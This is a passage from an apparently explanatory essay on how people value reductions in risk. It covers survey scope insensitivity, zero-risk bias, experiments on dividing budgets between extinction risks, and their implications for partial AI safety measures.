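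| Source of the sum | Per US or European household per year | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, median of climate studies | $135 | Less climate change, with details varying by study |
| Himmler and colleagues, median | €120 (about $150) | Outbreak warning, with no stated cut in risk |
| Shulman and Thornley, cost of the programme | About $300 | A cut of at least 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe over ten years |
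| $100,000 a person, spread over 20 years | About $12,500 | Removal of a 1% risk of death |

The last two rows assume 2.5 people per household. The sum inferred from the value of a statistical life is about 90 times the climate median, but the two don't necessarily conflict. At $10 million a life, a household of that size would pay $135 a year to cut each member's annual risk of death by about 1 in 185,000. Respondents may have had a benefit of that size in mind. Or they may have picked a sum that felt like a decent contribution to a good cause, which would explain why people offer similar amounts to reduce dangers as different as climate change and salmonella.

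There seems to be no survey of what the public would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Polls measure support for AI rules instead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

Even the modest sums in these surveys would add up to far more than current spending. If every American household paid $135 a year, that would raise about $18 billion, or $9 billion if people would really pay only half of what they say. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. But households might pay much less to reduce risks from AI than from climate change, and those already paying to reduce one danger would have less left for another.

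## How willingness to pay responds to the size of a risk reduction

People who would pay similar amounts to reduce very different dangers may be giving little thought to how much protection they get. Economists check for this with scope tests. They usually ask one group what it would pay for a small benefit and another group what it would pay for a larger one, then compare the answers.

Suppose people in one group would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and people in another would each pay $150 to cut it by 10 in 10,000. People would pay more for the larger cut, so the survey passes a weak test of whether willingness to pay rises with the size of the cut. But dividing each payment by the size of the cut gives a value per statistical life of $1 million in the first group and $150,000 in the second. A researcher could therefore get a value almost seven times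 as high by asking about the smaller cut. For the two values to agree, people in the second group would each have to pay about $1,000.

### Why payment should rise almost in proportion

James Hammitt, who studies risk at Harvard, explains the benchmark in an essay reprinted in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*, the proceedings of a workshop held in 2000. In the standard model, a person has income *w* and a probability *p* of dying this year. Her well-being is *A*(*w*) if she lives and *D*(*w*) if she dies, where *D* reflects things like what she leaves to her children. She wants to maximise the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

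(1 − *p*)*A*(*w*) + *pD*(*w*).

The rate at which she would trade money for a tiny cut in *p* is her value of a statistical life:

[*A*(*w*) − *D*(*w*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*A*′(*w*) + *pD*′(*w*)].

The numerator is how much better off she is alive than dead. The denominator is the well-being that one more dollar adds on average, where *A*′ is the amount it adds if she lives and *D*′ the amount if she dies.

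Buying safety lowers the rate at which a person will pay for more of it, for two reasons. She has less money left, so each further dollar matters more to her. She is also more likely to be alive to spend her money, which makes her slightly less willing to give it up. Economists call this second reason the dead-anyway effect. Both effects are small when the risk reduction is small. Hammitt considers someone with an income of $40,000, a 28-in-10,000 chance of dying this year and a value of statistical life of $5 million. He assumes that this value rises no faster than income, as the available studies suggest. She would then pay between $494 and $500 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000, and between $975 and $1,000 to cut it by 2 in 10,000. So she should pay at least 1.95 times as much for twice the risk reduction.

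The result doesn't require people to strictly maximise expected well-being, because most rival theories also treat small changes in probability almost linearly. But it fails if people have thresholds below which a risk feels like zero. Someone with a threshold of 27 in 10,000 would pay to reduce a risk to that level but nothing to reduce it further. Hammitt finds thresholds an unconvincing excuse, because they could just as easily produce the opposite pattern, in which people pay nothing for a cut that feels negligible and a large amount for one twice the size.

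### Birds in oil ponds

In the best-known failure of a scope test, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed shoppers in two Georgia malls in May and June 1991 for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. The questionnaire described migratory waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil, and wire-net covers that would keep them out. Each shopper read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and wrote down the most their household would pay for the covers.

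| Birds saved | Answers analysed | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The samples were large enough to rule out even a doubling, let alone a hundredfold increase. Given how much the answers varied, the average for 200,000 birds could plausibly have been anywhere from somewhat lower than the average for 2,000 to about $37 higher. The researchers left out 350 of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number or objected to paying at all, but other ways of cleaning the data made no real difference. A companion experiment comparing protection from small oil spills with protection from all spills gave similar results.

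Exxon paid for the bird study while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It wanted to discredit such surveys, so it benefited when payments stayed flat. But Desvousges recalls that he expected the survey to pass the scope test and was surprised when it didn't. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) set standards for surveys used to claim damages. It cited the bird study and required a scope test on independent samples.

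The bird study is weaker evidence about risk than its fame suggests, because each additional bird saved can be worth less than the last. Someone who cares only that the species survives could reasonably pay the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, if neither loss would threaten it. Hammitt concedes that it is unclear how much more people should pay for a larger amount of an environmental good. Diminishing value doesn't complicate probabilities in the same way. Under expected value, cutting the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points is worth ten times as much as cutting it by half a point, whatever the disaster would destroy.

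### Surveys about people's own risk of death

Hammitt and John Graham looked for every contingent valuation study since 1980 that gave respondents a numerical reduction in a health risk. They found 25, of which only 14 made it possible to see how willingness to pay varied with the size of the reduction. Eleven of the 14 passed the weak test, since people were willing to pay significantly more for the larger reduction. These were six of the eight studies on fatal risks and five of the six on non-fatal risks. But in all 14, willingness to pay rose much less than proportionately.

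In a British survey from 1985 by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, respondents imagined a bus trip abroad that carried an 8-in-100,000 risk of death and said what they would pay for a safer bus. On average, they offered £137 to cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to cut it by 7 in 100,000. If payment had risen in proportion to the risk reduction, the second figure would have been about £240. The median was £50 for both. Although each person valued both cuts and could see that one was larger, 42% offered the same amount for both and 8% offered more for the smaller one.

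Hammitt and Graham's telephone survey about airbags also found that willingness to pay rose much less than in proportion to the risk reduction, according to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). People would pay only 23% more for a reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000, when proportional payment would be 100% more. They would pay 6% more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, when proportional payment would be 50% more.

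Better surveys have reduced the problem but not removed it. Maureen Cropper, Alan Krupnick and their colleagues invited people aged 40 to 75 to a research centre in Hamilton, Ontario, showed them risks on a grid of 1,000 squares, let them practise and tested their understanding. People were more likely to pay a given price for a cut of 5 in 10,000 a year than for a cut of 1 in 10,000, but payments didn't rise fivefold in any of the team's analyses. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) combined this survey with a national one in the United States and again found that payment rises with the size of the cut.

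The pattern also appears across surveys. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions from Environmental, Transport, and Health Policies* (Lindhjem, Navrud and colleagues, 2011) pooled stated-preference surveys from around the world and found that a country's income and the size of the risk reduction best explained why estimates of the value of a statistical life differ. The size of the reduction should hardly affect these estimates, and it did matter less among studies that had passed scope tests.

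### Helping people picture small risks

Poor understanding of small probabilities might explain much of people's failure to pay in proportion to the size of a risk reduction. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Someone who makes that mistake can't match her payment to the risk reduction even if she wants to.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested whether visual aids make willingness to pay respond more to the size of a risk reduction. They recruited Americans by telephone, mailed them a packet and called back to ask what they would pay for a side-impact airbag. The airbag cut the yearly risk of dying in a car crash from either 20 or 25 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. Some people got no visual aid. Others got a ladder of familiar risks, such as being struck by lightning or dying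 in a fire, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The rest got a sheet of 25,000 dots, on which a risk of 20 in 100,000 amounts to five dots. The figures below, for 1,104 people, come from Hammitt's summary of an earlier analysis.

| Visual aid | Median payment, cut of 5 in 100,000 | Median payment, cut of 10 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
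| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

Without an aid, people paid almost the same for both risk reductions, but with the dots they paid nearly twice as much for the one that was twice as large. The dots lowered the median payment for the small reduction by $73 and raised the median for the large one by $50. In the published paper, payments depended on the size of the reduction with each of the three aids, and with the logarithmic ladder and the dots they were consistent with being proportional to it.

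This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it is less certain than it looks. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the ratio for the dots could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 2.9. The difference between the dots group and the group with no aid is of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05, calculated from the published standard errors).

The two cuts also began from different baselines. Going from 25 to 15 in 100,000 removes 40% of the risk, while going from 20 to 15 removes 25%, so someone who pays by the percentage removed would offer 1.6 times as much for the larger cut. That fits the results for all three visual aids, so the experiment can't show that the aids taught people to value the absolute reduction, which determines how many lives are saved.

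### Paying extra for zero

Payments sometimes rise sharply when the risk is eliminated. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked parents about an insecticide that caused 15 cases of each of two kinds of poisoning per 10,000 bottles. On average, parents would pay an extra $2.38 a bottle to cut both risks from 15 to 5, and $8.09 to eliminate them. They would thus pay $5.71 to prevent the last five cases of each kind, more than twice what they would pay to prevent the first ten.

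Zero-risk bias can lead people to prefer a policy that prevents less harm. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, asked respondents to rank three ways of cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the options each prevented six cases a year across both sites. The third prevented only five but eliminated the risk at the smaller site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the better options.

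People may have sensible reasons to want a risk eliminated. They can then stop monitoring it and worrying about it, and it is easier to check that a danger is gone than that it has shrunk. They may also give small probabilities more weight than an expected-value calculation would. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated such weights in 1992 from choices between gambles. With their weights for losses, going from a 5% risk to zero counts almost twice as much as going from 10% to 5%. The same weights predict that payment for reductions between 10% and 5% is almost proportional to their size, so they can account for the jump at zero but not for flat payments before it.

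The jump can also mislead designers of scope tests. If one group values halving the chance of extinction and another values eliminating it, the second group may pay three times as much because of the word "eliminate", and the survey will seem to show that people respond to the size of the reduction. A fair test has to leave some risk after both reductions.

### What could explain flat payments

Suppose a group of people would each pay $40 a year to cut the chance of extinction this century from 10% to 9.5%. The main explanations for scope insensitivity lead to different predictions about how much a similar group would pay to cut it from 10% to 5%, a reduction ten times as large.

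| Explanation | Predicted payment for the 5-point cut |
|---|---|
| The payment expresses an attitude | About $40 |
| People don't grasp small numbers | Well above $40, and nearer $400 with good visual aids |
| People judge each cut by itself | About $40 alone, and clearly more if they see both cuts |
| People substitute their own odds | About $160, if they give half the weight to a prior belief in a 1-point cut |
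| Income limits | About $400, or $40 for people with no more to spare |

On the attitude account, a person who says "$40" is expressing how strongly she feels about the cause, as if she were picking a number on a scale. The bird study fits this account well, and so do the 42% of bus passengers who gave the same sum twice. If it is the full explanation, a payment survey on extinction would measure much the same thing as ratings of badness, but in dollars. The visual-aid results count against that, because looking at a sheet of dots shouldn't change someone's attitude to car safety.

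If the problem is a poor grasp of numbers, people should give better answers about large risks than small ones. Most people can picture a fall from 10% to 5% as going from 100 dots to 50 on a page of 1,000, but they would struggle to picture a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. So people might respond better to large cuts in extinction risk than they did to the airbag questions, while a programme that lowers the risk by one in a million would still be hard to value. Numeracy can't be the only problem, though, because the Ontario survey used a grid, practice questions and a comprehension test, and willingness to pay still didn't rise in proportion to the risk reduction.

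It is also hard to judge a benefit by itself. A survey respondent who reads about just one number of birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000, has nothing to compare it with. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study by Desvousges and colleagues, points out in his 2010 foreword to it that buyers in a market, by contrast, see the alternatives side by side. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that payment questions place unrealistic mental demands on respondents, who have to work out their preferences during the survey.

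Letting people compare options makes them more sensitive to scope. In an experiment Boyle cites, people responded more to scope when they chose between options than when they valued one programme as a whole. But comparison may also lead people to give the answer that looks consistent, and many of the bus passengers who could compare still offered the same amount for both. For extinction, side-by-side questions would probably give a ratio above one, and researchers would have to decide whether that reflects what people want or just the layout of the questions.

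People may also replace the odds in the questionnaire with their own. The economist Kip Viscusi proposed that they average the stated reduction with what they already believed the measure would achieve. Someone who expects any programme to cut extinction risk by one point, and gives her own view and the survey's equal weight, would treat a half-point cut as 0.75 points and a 5-point cut as 3 points. Her payment would rise fourfold rather than tenfold, even though it was proportional to the cut she believed in. This matters more for extinction than for road safety, because lay estimates of extinction risk range from 5% down to 1 in 15 million. Someone who holds the lower estimate can't believe in a 5-point cut. She may instead read the two cuts as "a twentieth" and "a half" of the risk she believes in, so her payments would still differ tenfold but both would be almost nothing.

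Income limits can justify paying about the same for small and large risk reductions only when the payments are very large. At $5 million a life, the person in Hammitt's example would value a half-percentage-point cut in her own risk of dying this year at up to $25,000. If her value of life falls in proportion to her income as she pays, she would actually give up about $18,600 of her $40,000 income. For a 5-point cut, which is ten times as large, she would give up almost all of it, or roughly twice as much. But someone with the same income who offers $40 for the smaller cut is nowhere near this limit, and by the same calculation should pay $398 for the larger one.

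No single explanation fits all the evidence. Visual aids and comparison both improve answers, which suggests that part of the problem lies in how researchers ask the question. The rest most likely comes from people using the payment to express an attitude, since so many give the same round sum whatever they are buying. If that is right, payments in a clear survey about extinction would rise with the size of the risk reduction, but a tenfold larger reduction would raise them by much less than tenfold.

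### The defense of the surveys

In the discussion after Hammitt's talk, Richard Carson, an economist who helped to develop contingent valuation, argued for a more lenient standard than proportionality. Proportionality follows from the textbook model of risk, he said, but other models exist, and evidence from actual markets is either absent or inconsistent with it. He thought proportional answers were "nice but not essential", in the words of the Environmental Law Institute summary, but he would be disturbed if people refused to pay more for a larger reduction.

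By this standard, most surveys do reasonably well, including 11 of the 14 in Hammitt and Graham's review. Carson was hardly neutral, since he co-wrote the national survey of what US households would pay to prevent another *Exxon Valdez* spill. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues 2003) describes and defends that survey. But Exxon had paid for the bird study, and who funded each side doesn't determine whose standard is right.

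The lenient standard seems reasonable for testing whether people care at all about the size of a benefit. It also keeps surveys from failing when respondents have sensible doubts. Some of the Ontario respondents who refused to pay anything said that the risk change was too small or that they couldn't afford it.

Hammitt's reply shows why the standard is too lenient for setting budgets. He worried that a government could do better by splitting a risk reduction into small parts. If people would pay $40 for a half-point cut in extinction risk and $60 for a 5-point cut, the survey passes Carson's test. Yet ten half-point programmes, valued separately, would seem to be worth $400 per person, while one programme that cut the risk by the same total would seem to be worth $60. Carson may be right that people's real purchases are no more consistent than their survey answers. If so, the surveys describe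 people accurately, but there is no single price per unit of safety for a government to use.

The $60 figure would still show that people want the larger risk reduction, and roughly how much tax they would accept for that programme. But it would be of little use for estimating how much they would accept for a programme of a different size.

### No direct test for extinction

No published experiment seems to have asked people what they would pay for reductions of different sizes in the probability of extinction or a global catastrophe. The claim that people are insensitive to the size of such reductions is inferred from surveys about birds, buses, airbags and insecticide.

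The nearest evidence is mixed. People who had first considered a risk to one city still set a far higher threshold for acting on a risk to the whole world than the number of people at risk would justify, but participants in the NASA forums were less willing to act when a continental disaster became less likely. Elga et al. (2025) varied how far spending could lower the probability of several disasters, but measured how people divided a fixed budget rather than how much they would pay.

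The inference could be wrong in either direction. Extinction risks of several percent are easier to picture than the tiny risks in most mortality surveys, which should make people more sensitive to the size of the reduction. But people have some experience of buying safer cars but not of buying a lower chance of extinction, so they may rely on their general attitude even more than the shoppers did.

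A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could set the baseline risk at 10% and randomly assign respondents to value a tax-funded programme that lowers it to 9.5%, one that lowers it to 5%, or both, with dots to show the change. Afterwards, all respondents could say what risk reduction they had believed. If answers varied as widely relative to their average as they did in the bird study, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of the average payment.

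## How people divide a budget between several disasters

Payment surveys ask people to turn a change in probability into dollars, which they seem to find hard. Budget experiments avoid that step by asking people to divide a fixed total. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to each play the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Their task was to divide an imaginary $100 million between three unrelated disasters so as to make it as likely as possible that none of them happened.

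Participants saw each disaster's baseline risk and its "addressability", the researchers' term for how many percentage points the whole $100 million would take off that risk. Spending half the money would take off half as many points.

### Why the less survivable disaster deserves more

Any one of the disasters would end humanity, so people have to survive them all. If the disasters are independent, the probability of that is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one:

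*S* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>) × (*s*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>) × (*s*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub>).

For each disaster, *s* is the baseline survival probability (one minus the baseline risk), *a* is the addressability and *v* is the share of the budget.

Suppose there are only two dangers, a pandemic that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving and a war that it has a 60% chance of surviving. Spending the full budget on either one would raise the chance of surviving it by 40 percentage points.

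| Spending | Survive the pandemic | Survive the war | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All on the pandemic | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Half on each | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| All on the war | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Spending everything on the war removes that danger completely, which would appeal to someone with a zero-risk bias, but it is the worst way to spend the money. Surviving the war is useful only if humanity also survives the pandemic. A percentage point of extra protection against the war therefore helps only in the 20% of cases where humanity survives the pandemic, while a point against the pandemic helps in the 60% of cases where it survives the war.

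This can outweigh large differences in effect. Elga and colleagues give an example of two disasters with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

In general, the next dollar does the most good against the danger with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability. Spending on a danger raises its ratio, so the best plan is to spend on the danger with the lowest ratio until its ratio matches the next lowest, then on both so that their ratios rise together. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for the pandemic (0.2 ÷ 0.4) and 1.5 for the war. Spending the full budget on the pandemic raises its ratio by 1, to 1.5, so all of it should go there, and any further money should be split evenly. If the budget could add only 20 points against the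 pandemic but still 40 against the war, the pandemic should still get three-quarters of the money.

Most public spending doesn't work like this. If each disaster threatened a different city of the same size, preventing one would be just as valuable whether or not the others happened. A planner would then maximize the total risk reduction by spending everything on the danger that the money would reduce most, whatever the baseline risks.

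### What participants did

The first experiment, in November 2023, had 783 people each solve six problems from a set of 120. They correctly gave more money to more addressable disasters, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive.

The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which here runs from 0 when one disaster gets everything to 1.10 when each of the three gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. The comparison may exaggerate how evenly individuals spread their money, because it appears to use the participants' average allocation for each problem. If half of them gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the average would look like an even split between the two.

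Averaging doesn't explain the neglect of baseline survival. To measure it, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule in which a disaster's share of the budget is proportional to

exp(−β<sub>*s*</sub> × its share of total survival probability + β<sub>*a*</sub> × its share of total addressability).

The two weights, β<sub>*s*</sub> and β<sub>*a*</sub>, measure how strongly an allocation responds to each number. The researchers also fitted the rule to the best allocations for comparison.

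| Allocations | Weight on baseline survival | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Experiment 1, risks described | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Experiment 2, survival described | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| Experiment 2, survival and multiplying factors described | 0.40 | 3.31 |

Suppose three disasters have survival probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and spending the whole budget on any one of them would add 30 percentage points. With the weights from the first experiment, the rule gives them 39%, 33% and 28% of the money. The allocation that maximizes the chance of surviving all three is 83%, 17% and nothing. A typical participant would still get about four-fifths of the possible gain, since the chance of surviving all three is 4.8% without spending, 10.8% with the participants' weights and 12.2% with the best allocation.

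The second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether people were neglecting survival because the instructions described only risks. One group of 797 people read how likely humanity was to avoid each disaster and how much the budget would raise that probability. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply it, which would be 3 for the pandemic and 1.67 for the war in the earlier example. Ranking the dangers by these factors gives the correct order, so participants did not have to calculate any ratios.

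Neither version helped. The factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those recruited for that version failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the others, and even those who passed did no better.

Elga and colleagues conclude that the descriptions made little difference, and the allocations in the three versions were highly correlated (0.83 to 0.90). But their t-tests could not have found a difference in average allocations, because the three shares always add up to the whole budget and so average a third in every version. Emphasizing survival may have made allocations worse. The fitted weight on baseline survival fell by more than half, although the paper gives no margins of error for the weights, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The correlation between people's allocations and the best ones also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52.

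### The proposed explanation and remedy

The researchers think people use rules of thumb that suit problems where benefits add up. They compare this with grocery shopping, where people are fairly good at choosing by price per ounce because the value of one item hardly depends on the others. When several dangers could each end humanity, the value of reducing one depends on how likely people are to survive the rest.

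That explains why participants paid attention to addressability, but not why they spread the money. Someone who only added up the benefits would spend everything on the most addressable danger, and the researchers found that this strategy did not fit the data. People spread money in other settings too. For example, they often divide their retirement contributions evenly between whatever funds are on offer. Elga and colleagues say they don't know why participants settled on these rules.

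Their proposed remedy is to have officials choose between complete budgets instead of comparing individual projects. Each budget would be labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, which is the chance that at least one of the disasters happens. In the example of the pandemic and the war, officials would see three plans that cut the total risk by 24, 20 and 8 percentage points, and would only have to pick the highest number. Analysts would still have to estimate every risk and calculate the totals. The paper includes no test of this remedy.

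*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine experiments with 3,653 people, including a sample of managers. In one example, success requires two independent events with probabilities of 20% and 40%. Raising the 20% to 35% and raising the 40% to 70% both give a 14% chance of success. People preferred to improve the less likely event, and still did when the alternative was raising the 40% to 74%, which would have given them a better overall chance.

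The difference in format may explain the conflict. Lewis and colleagues had people evaluate improvements to one event or the other, so participants couldn't spread their money. In the experiments by Elga and colleagues, the best plan was often to concentrate money on one danger, so people who spread it gave that danger too little. Lewis and colleagues also found signs that less attentive participants favoured the larger improvement, whichever event it applied to.

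The results on the remedy are mixed. When Lewis and colleagues showed participants the overall chance of success, people still invested more in the less likely event. This suggests that a label with the reduction in total risk may not be enough if people can see which danger is worst. But the preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same decision as a choice between two complete lotteries. Choosing between complete budgets is closer to this lottery choice, so the remedy could well work if the budgets don't draw attention to individual dangers.

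### When survival is likely anyway

The experiments used much larger risks than most people would consider realistic. When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that the disasters in the paper's illustration had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity a less than 0.08% chance of surviving all three. The commenter thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. In that case, one can add up the reductions in each risk, and the money should go wherever it buys the largest reduction per dollar.

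Elga agreed that baselines matter little when all risks are close to zero, and noted that Toby Ord makes the same point in *The Precipice*. Elga also calculated how much they matter when risks are larger. If two dangers have survival probabilities *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, increasing the first by a small amount *x* raises the overall chance of survival by *xs*<sub>2</sub>, while increasing the second by *x* raises it by *xs*<sub>1</sub>, so the benefits differ by a factor of *s*<sub>2</sub>/*s*<sub>1</sub>. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, the benefit is 10% larger when the improvement applies to the more serious danger. With 80% and 99%, it is about 24% larger.

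The objection seems right about baselines, but it doesn't address people's habit of spreading money. Suppose humanity has a 97% chance of surviving each of three dangers, and the whole budget could cut the first risk by 2 points or either of the others by half a point. Spending everything on the first danger cuts the total risk by about 2 points, and an even split cuts it by about 1. Under the rule fitted to the first experiment, the first danger gets 62% of the money, and the total risk falls by about 1.4 points. People who spread their money could therefore lose more than a quarter of the benefit even where baselines hardly matter.

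Some spreading of a budget across disasters may be wise in practice. The experiments assumed that every dollar has the same effect, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic for most situations. The first few million dollars spent on a neglected danger usually achieve more than the last few million spent on a well-funded one. Because their participants were lay people, they recommend repeating the work with policymakers.

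How much it matters if people neglect baselines also depends on how large they believe the risks are. The Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of avoiding one. For someone who believes that, a percentage point of protection against AI is worth 3.3 times as much as a point against a danger that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving. For someone who puts the total risk of extinction at one in 15 million, the baselines make no practical difference.

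### Gambling with a small chance of losing everything

Participants in budget tasks face no consequences if a disaster happens. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with real, though small, stakes. Players chose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of causing "extinction", after which the player had to sit through the remaining choices without earning anything.

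In the Keep version, which 90 people played, extinction ended all future earnings but players kept what they had already earned. In the Lose version, which 67 people played, extinction wiped out past earnings too.

The best strategy in Keep follows from comparing the two lotteries at each point. The risky one pays 4.75p on average and the safe one 0.5p, so taking the risk gains 4.25p. The price is a 5% chance of losing all future earnings. Since 5% of 85p is 4.25p, the risk is worth taking only when a player expects to earn less than 85p from the choices that remain. A player who takes the risky lottery from now on expects to earn

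95p × (1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>)

from *n* more choices, which is just under 85p when *n* is 43. She should therefore play safe for the first 56 choices and take the risk in the last 44, when she has little future left to lose.

In Lose, the player's savings are also at stake. On the last choice, she should take the risk only if she has less than 85p. The best strategy depends on luck, since a player who wins early has more to protect, but it generally involves taking more risks at the start and fewer later. A player who had to decide in advance how many risks to take should choose the risky lottery about eight times. She would expect to earn about 57p, only slightly more than the 50p she would get by always playing safe.

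| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| What extinction takes away | Future earnings | Past and future earnings |
| Survival to the end under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |
| Participants who survived to the end | 23% | 57% |
| Estimated share choosing the risky lottery at the halfway point | 47% | 10% |

Participants clearly understood the difference between the versions, as they took far more risks in Keep, where extinction cost them less, and took more as the end approached. In Lose, they became more careful over time, as they should have, and their survival rate was not significantly different from the best strategy's. In Keep, significantly more people survived than would have under the best strategy, so Maier and colleagues conclude that people were risk-averse there but not in Lose. They suggest that people may treat losing money they have saved as a loss, but not losing the chance to earn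 more.

Participants in Keep were risk-averse overall, but they took too many risks early, when they had the most to lose, and too few late. The chance of surviving depends only on how many risks a player takes, not on when she takes them, and a 23% survival rate corresponds to about 29 risky choices instead of 44. Yet at the halfway point, when the best strategy was still to play safe, nearly half of participants were choosing the risky lottery. *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, an earlier conference abstract by Maier, Kellen and colleagues, emphasized the early mistakes and described people as "far too risk-seeking in early trials".

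Keep is the closer parallel to human extinction, which would prevent everything people might achieve later without undoing what they have already achieved. The early risk-taking suggests that people neglect the lost future even when it is their own earnings over the next few minutes. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a later journal article with three experiments on the game, reports this neglect as one of players' main failings, along with scope insensitivity and a tendency to chase losses. It also finds that people generally choose sensible kinds of strategy.

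People's attitude to risk may also depend on whether a safe option exists. Maier and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Perfors and Van Dam, in which a rare event wiped out players' earnings but let them continue. When only the riskier of two lotteries could trigger this event, players avoided that lottery even when it was the better choice. When both could trigger it, players preferred the riskier lottery even when it was the worse choice.

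### Sensitive choices and insensitive payments

Participants in the budget experiments responded to addressability about as strongly as they should have, while people in payment surveys often offer nearly the same sum for a small risk reduction as for a large one. At least three differences between the tasks could explain this. People dividing a budget see several options side by side, which makes the size of each effect easier to judge. They also have to look at the numbers, which are clear and change from problem to problem. And because the total is fixed, they can't express concern about every disaster by offering a generous sum for each.

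The budget result is also weaker evidence about sensitivity to scope than it first seems. If every project in the experiment became half as effective, their relative effectiveness would stay the same, and the rule fitted to participants' choices would divide the money in the same way. In a payment survey, the same change should roughly halve what people offer. Someone can therefore be good at choosing the more effective of two programmes without knowing what either is worth to her.

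In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, a follow-up to the gambling game, players spent their own winnings on safety, which makes the study closer to a payment survey. The risk of extinction varied between 2.5%, 5% and 10% over 100 rounds, and players who went extinct lost all past and future earnings. In each round, every 2p a player invested halved the risk.

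The best investment depends on how much a player has to lose, counting savings and expected earnings. If she has £2 at stake and faces a 10% risk, the first 2p she invests removes 5 percentage points of risk, which is worth 10p. The next 2p removes 2.5 points, worth 5p, and the third removes 1.25 points, worth 2.5p. A fourth 2p would be worth less than it costs, so she should invest 6p. She should invest 4p against a 5% risk and 2p against a 2.5% risk.

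Players invested too much against the small risks and too little against the large ones, and they didn't adjust enough as the game went on. As a result, they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Payments in surveys also vary too little with the size of the danger, but the players made this mistake even with exact numbers, real money and plenty of practice.

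## What this predicts for AI safety measures that remove part of the risk

Most proposals to make AI safer would lower the risk of a catastrophe without removing it. Auditors can miss a dangerous ability, companies can report an incident too late, and testers can check only for problems they have thought of. Some of these measures would help far more than others, but the surveys about birds, buses and airbags suggest that the public might back a weak measure almost as readily as a strong one.

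### Three imaginary measures

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone this century. A licensing system would cut it to 5%, and a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would cut it to 9%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a computer will start a nuclear war that kills everyone, and that a ban on computers launching missiles would remove this separate risk. The table shows what a woman who would pay $10 for incident reporting would pay for licensing and the missile ban, depending on how she thinks about risk.

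| How she values a measure | Licensing (10% to 5%) | Incident reporting (10% to 9%) | Launch ban (1% to 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the cut | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| The same whatever the size of the cut | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| With a premium for reaching zero | $56 | $10 | $38 |
| Only while the risk is above 5% | $50 | $10 | $0 |

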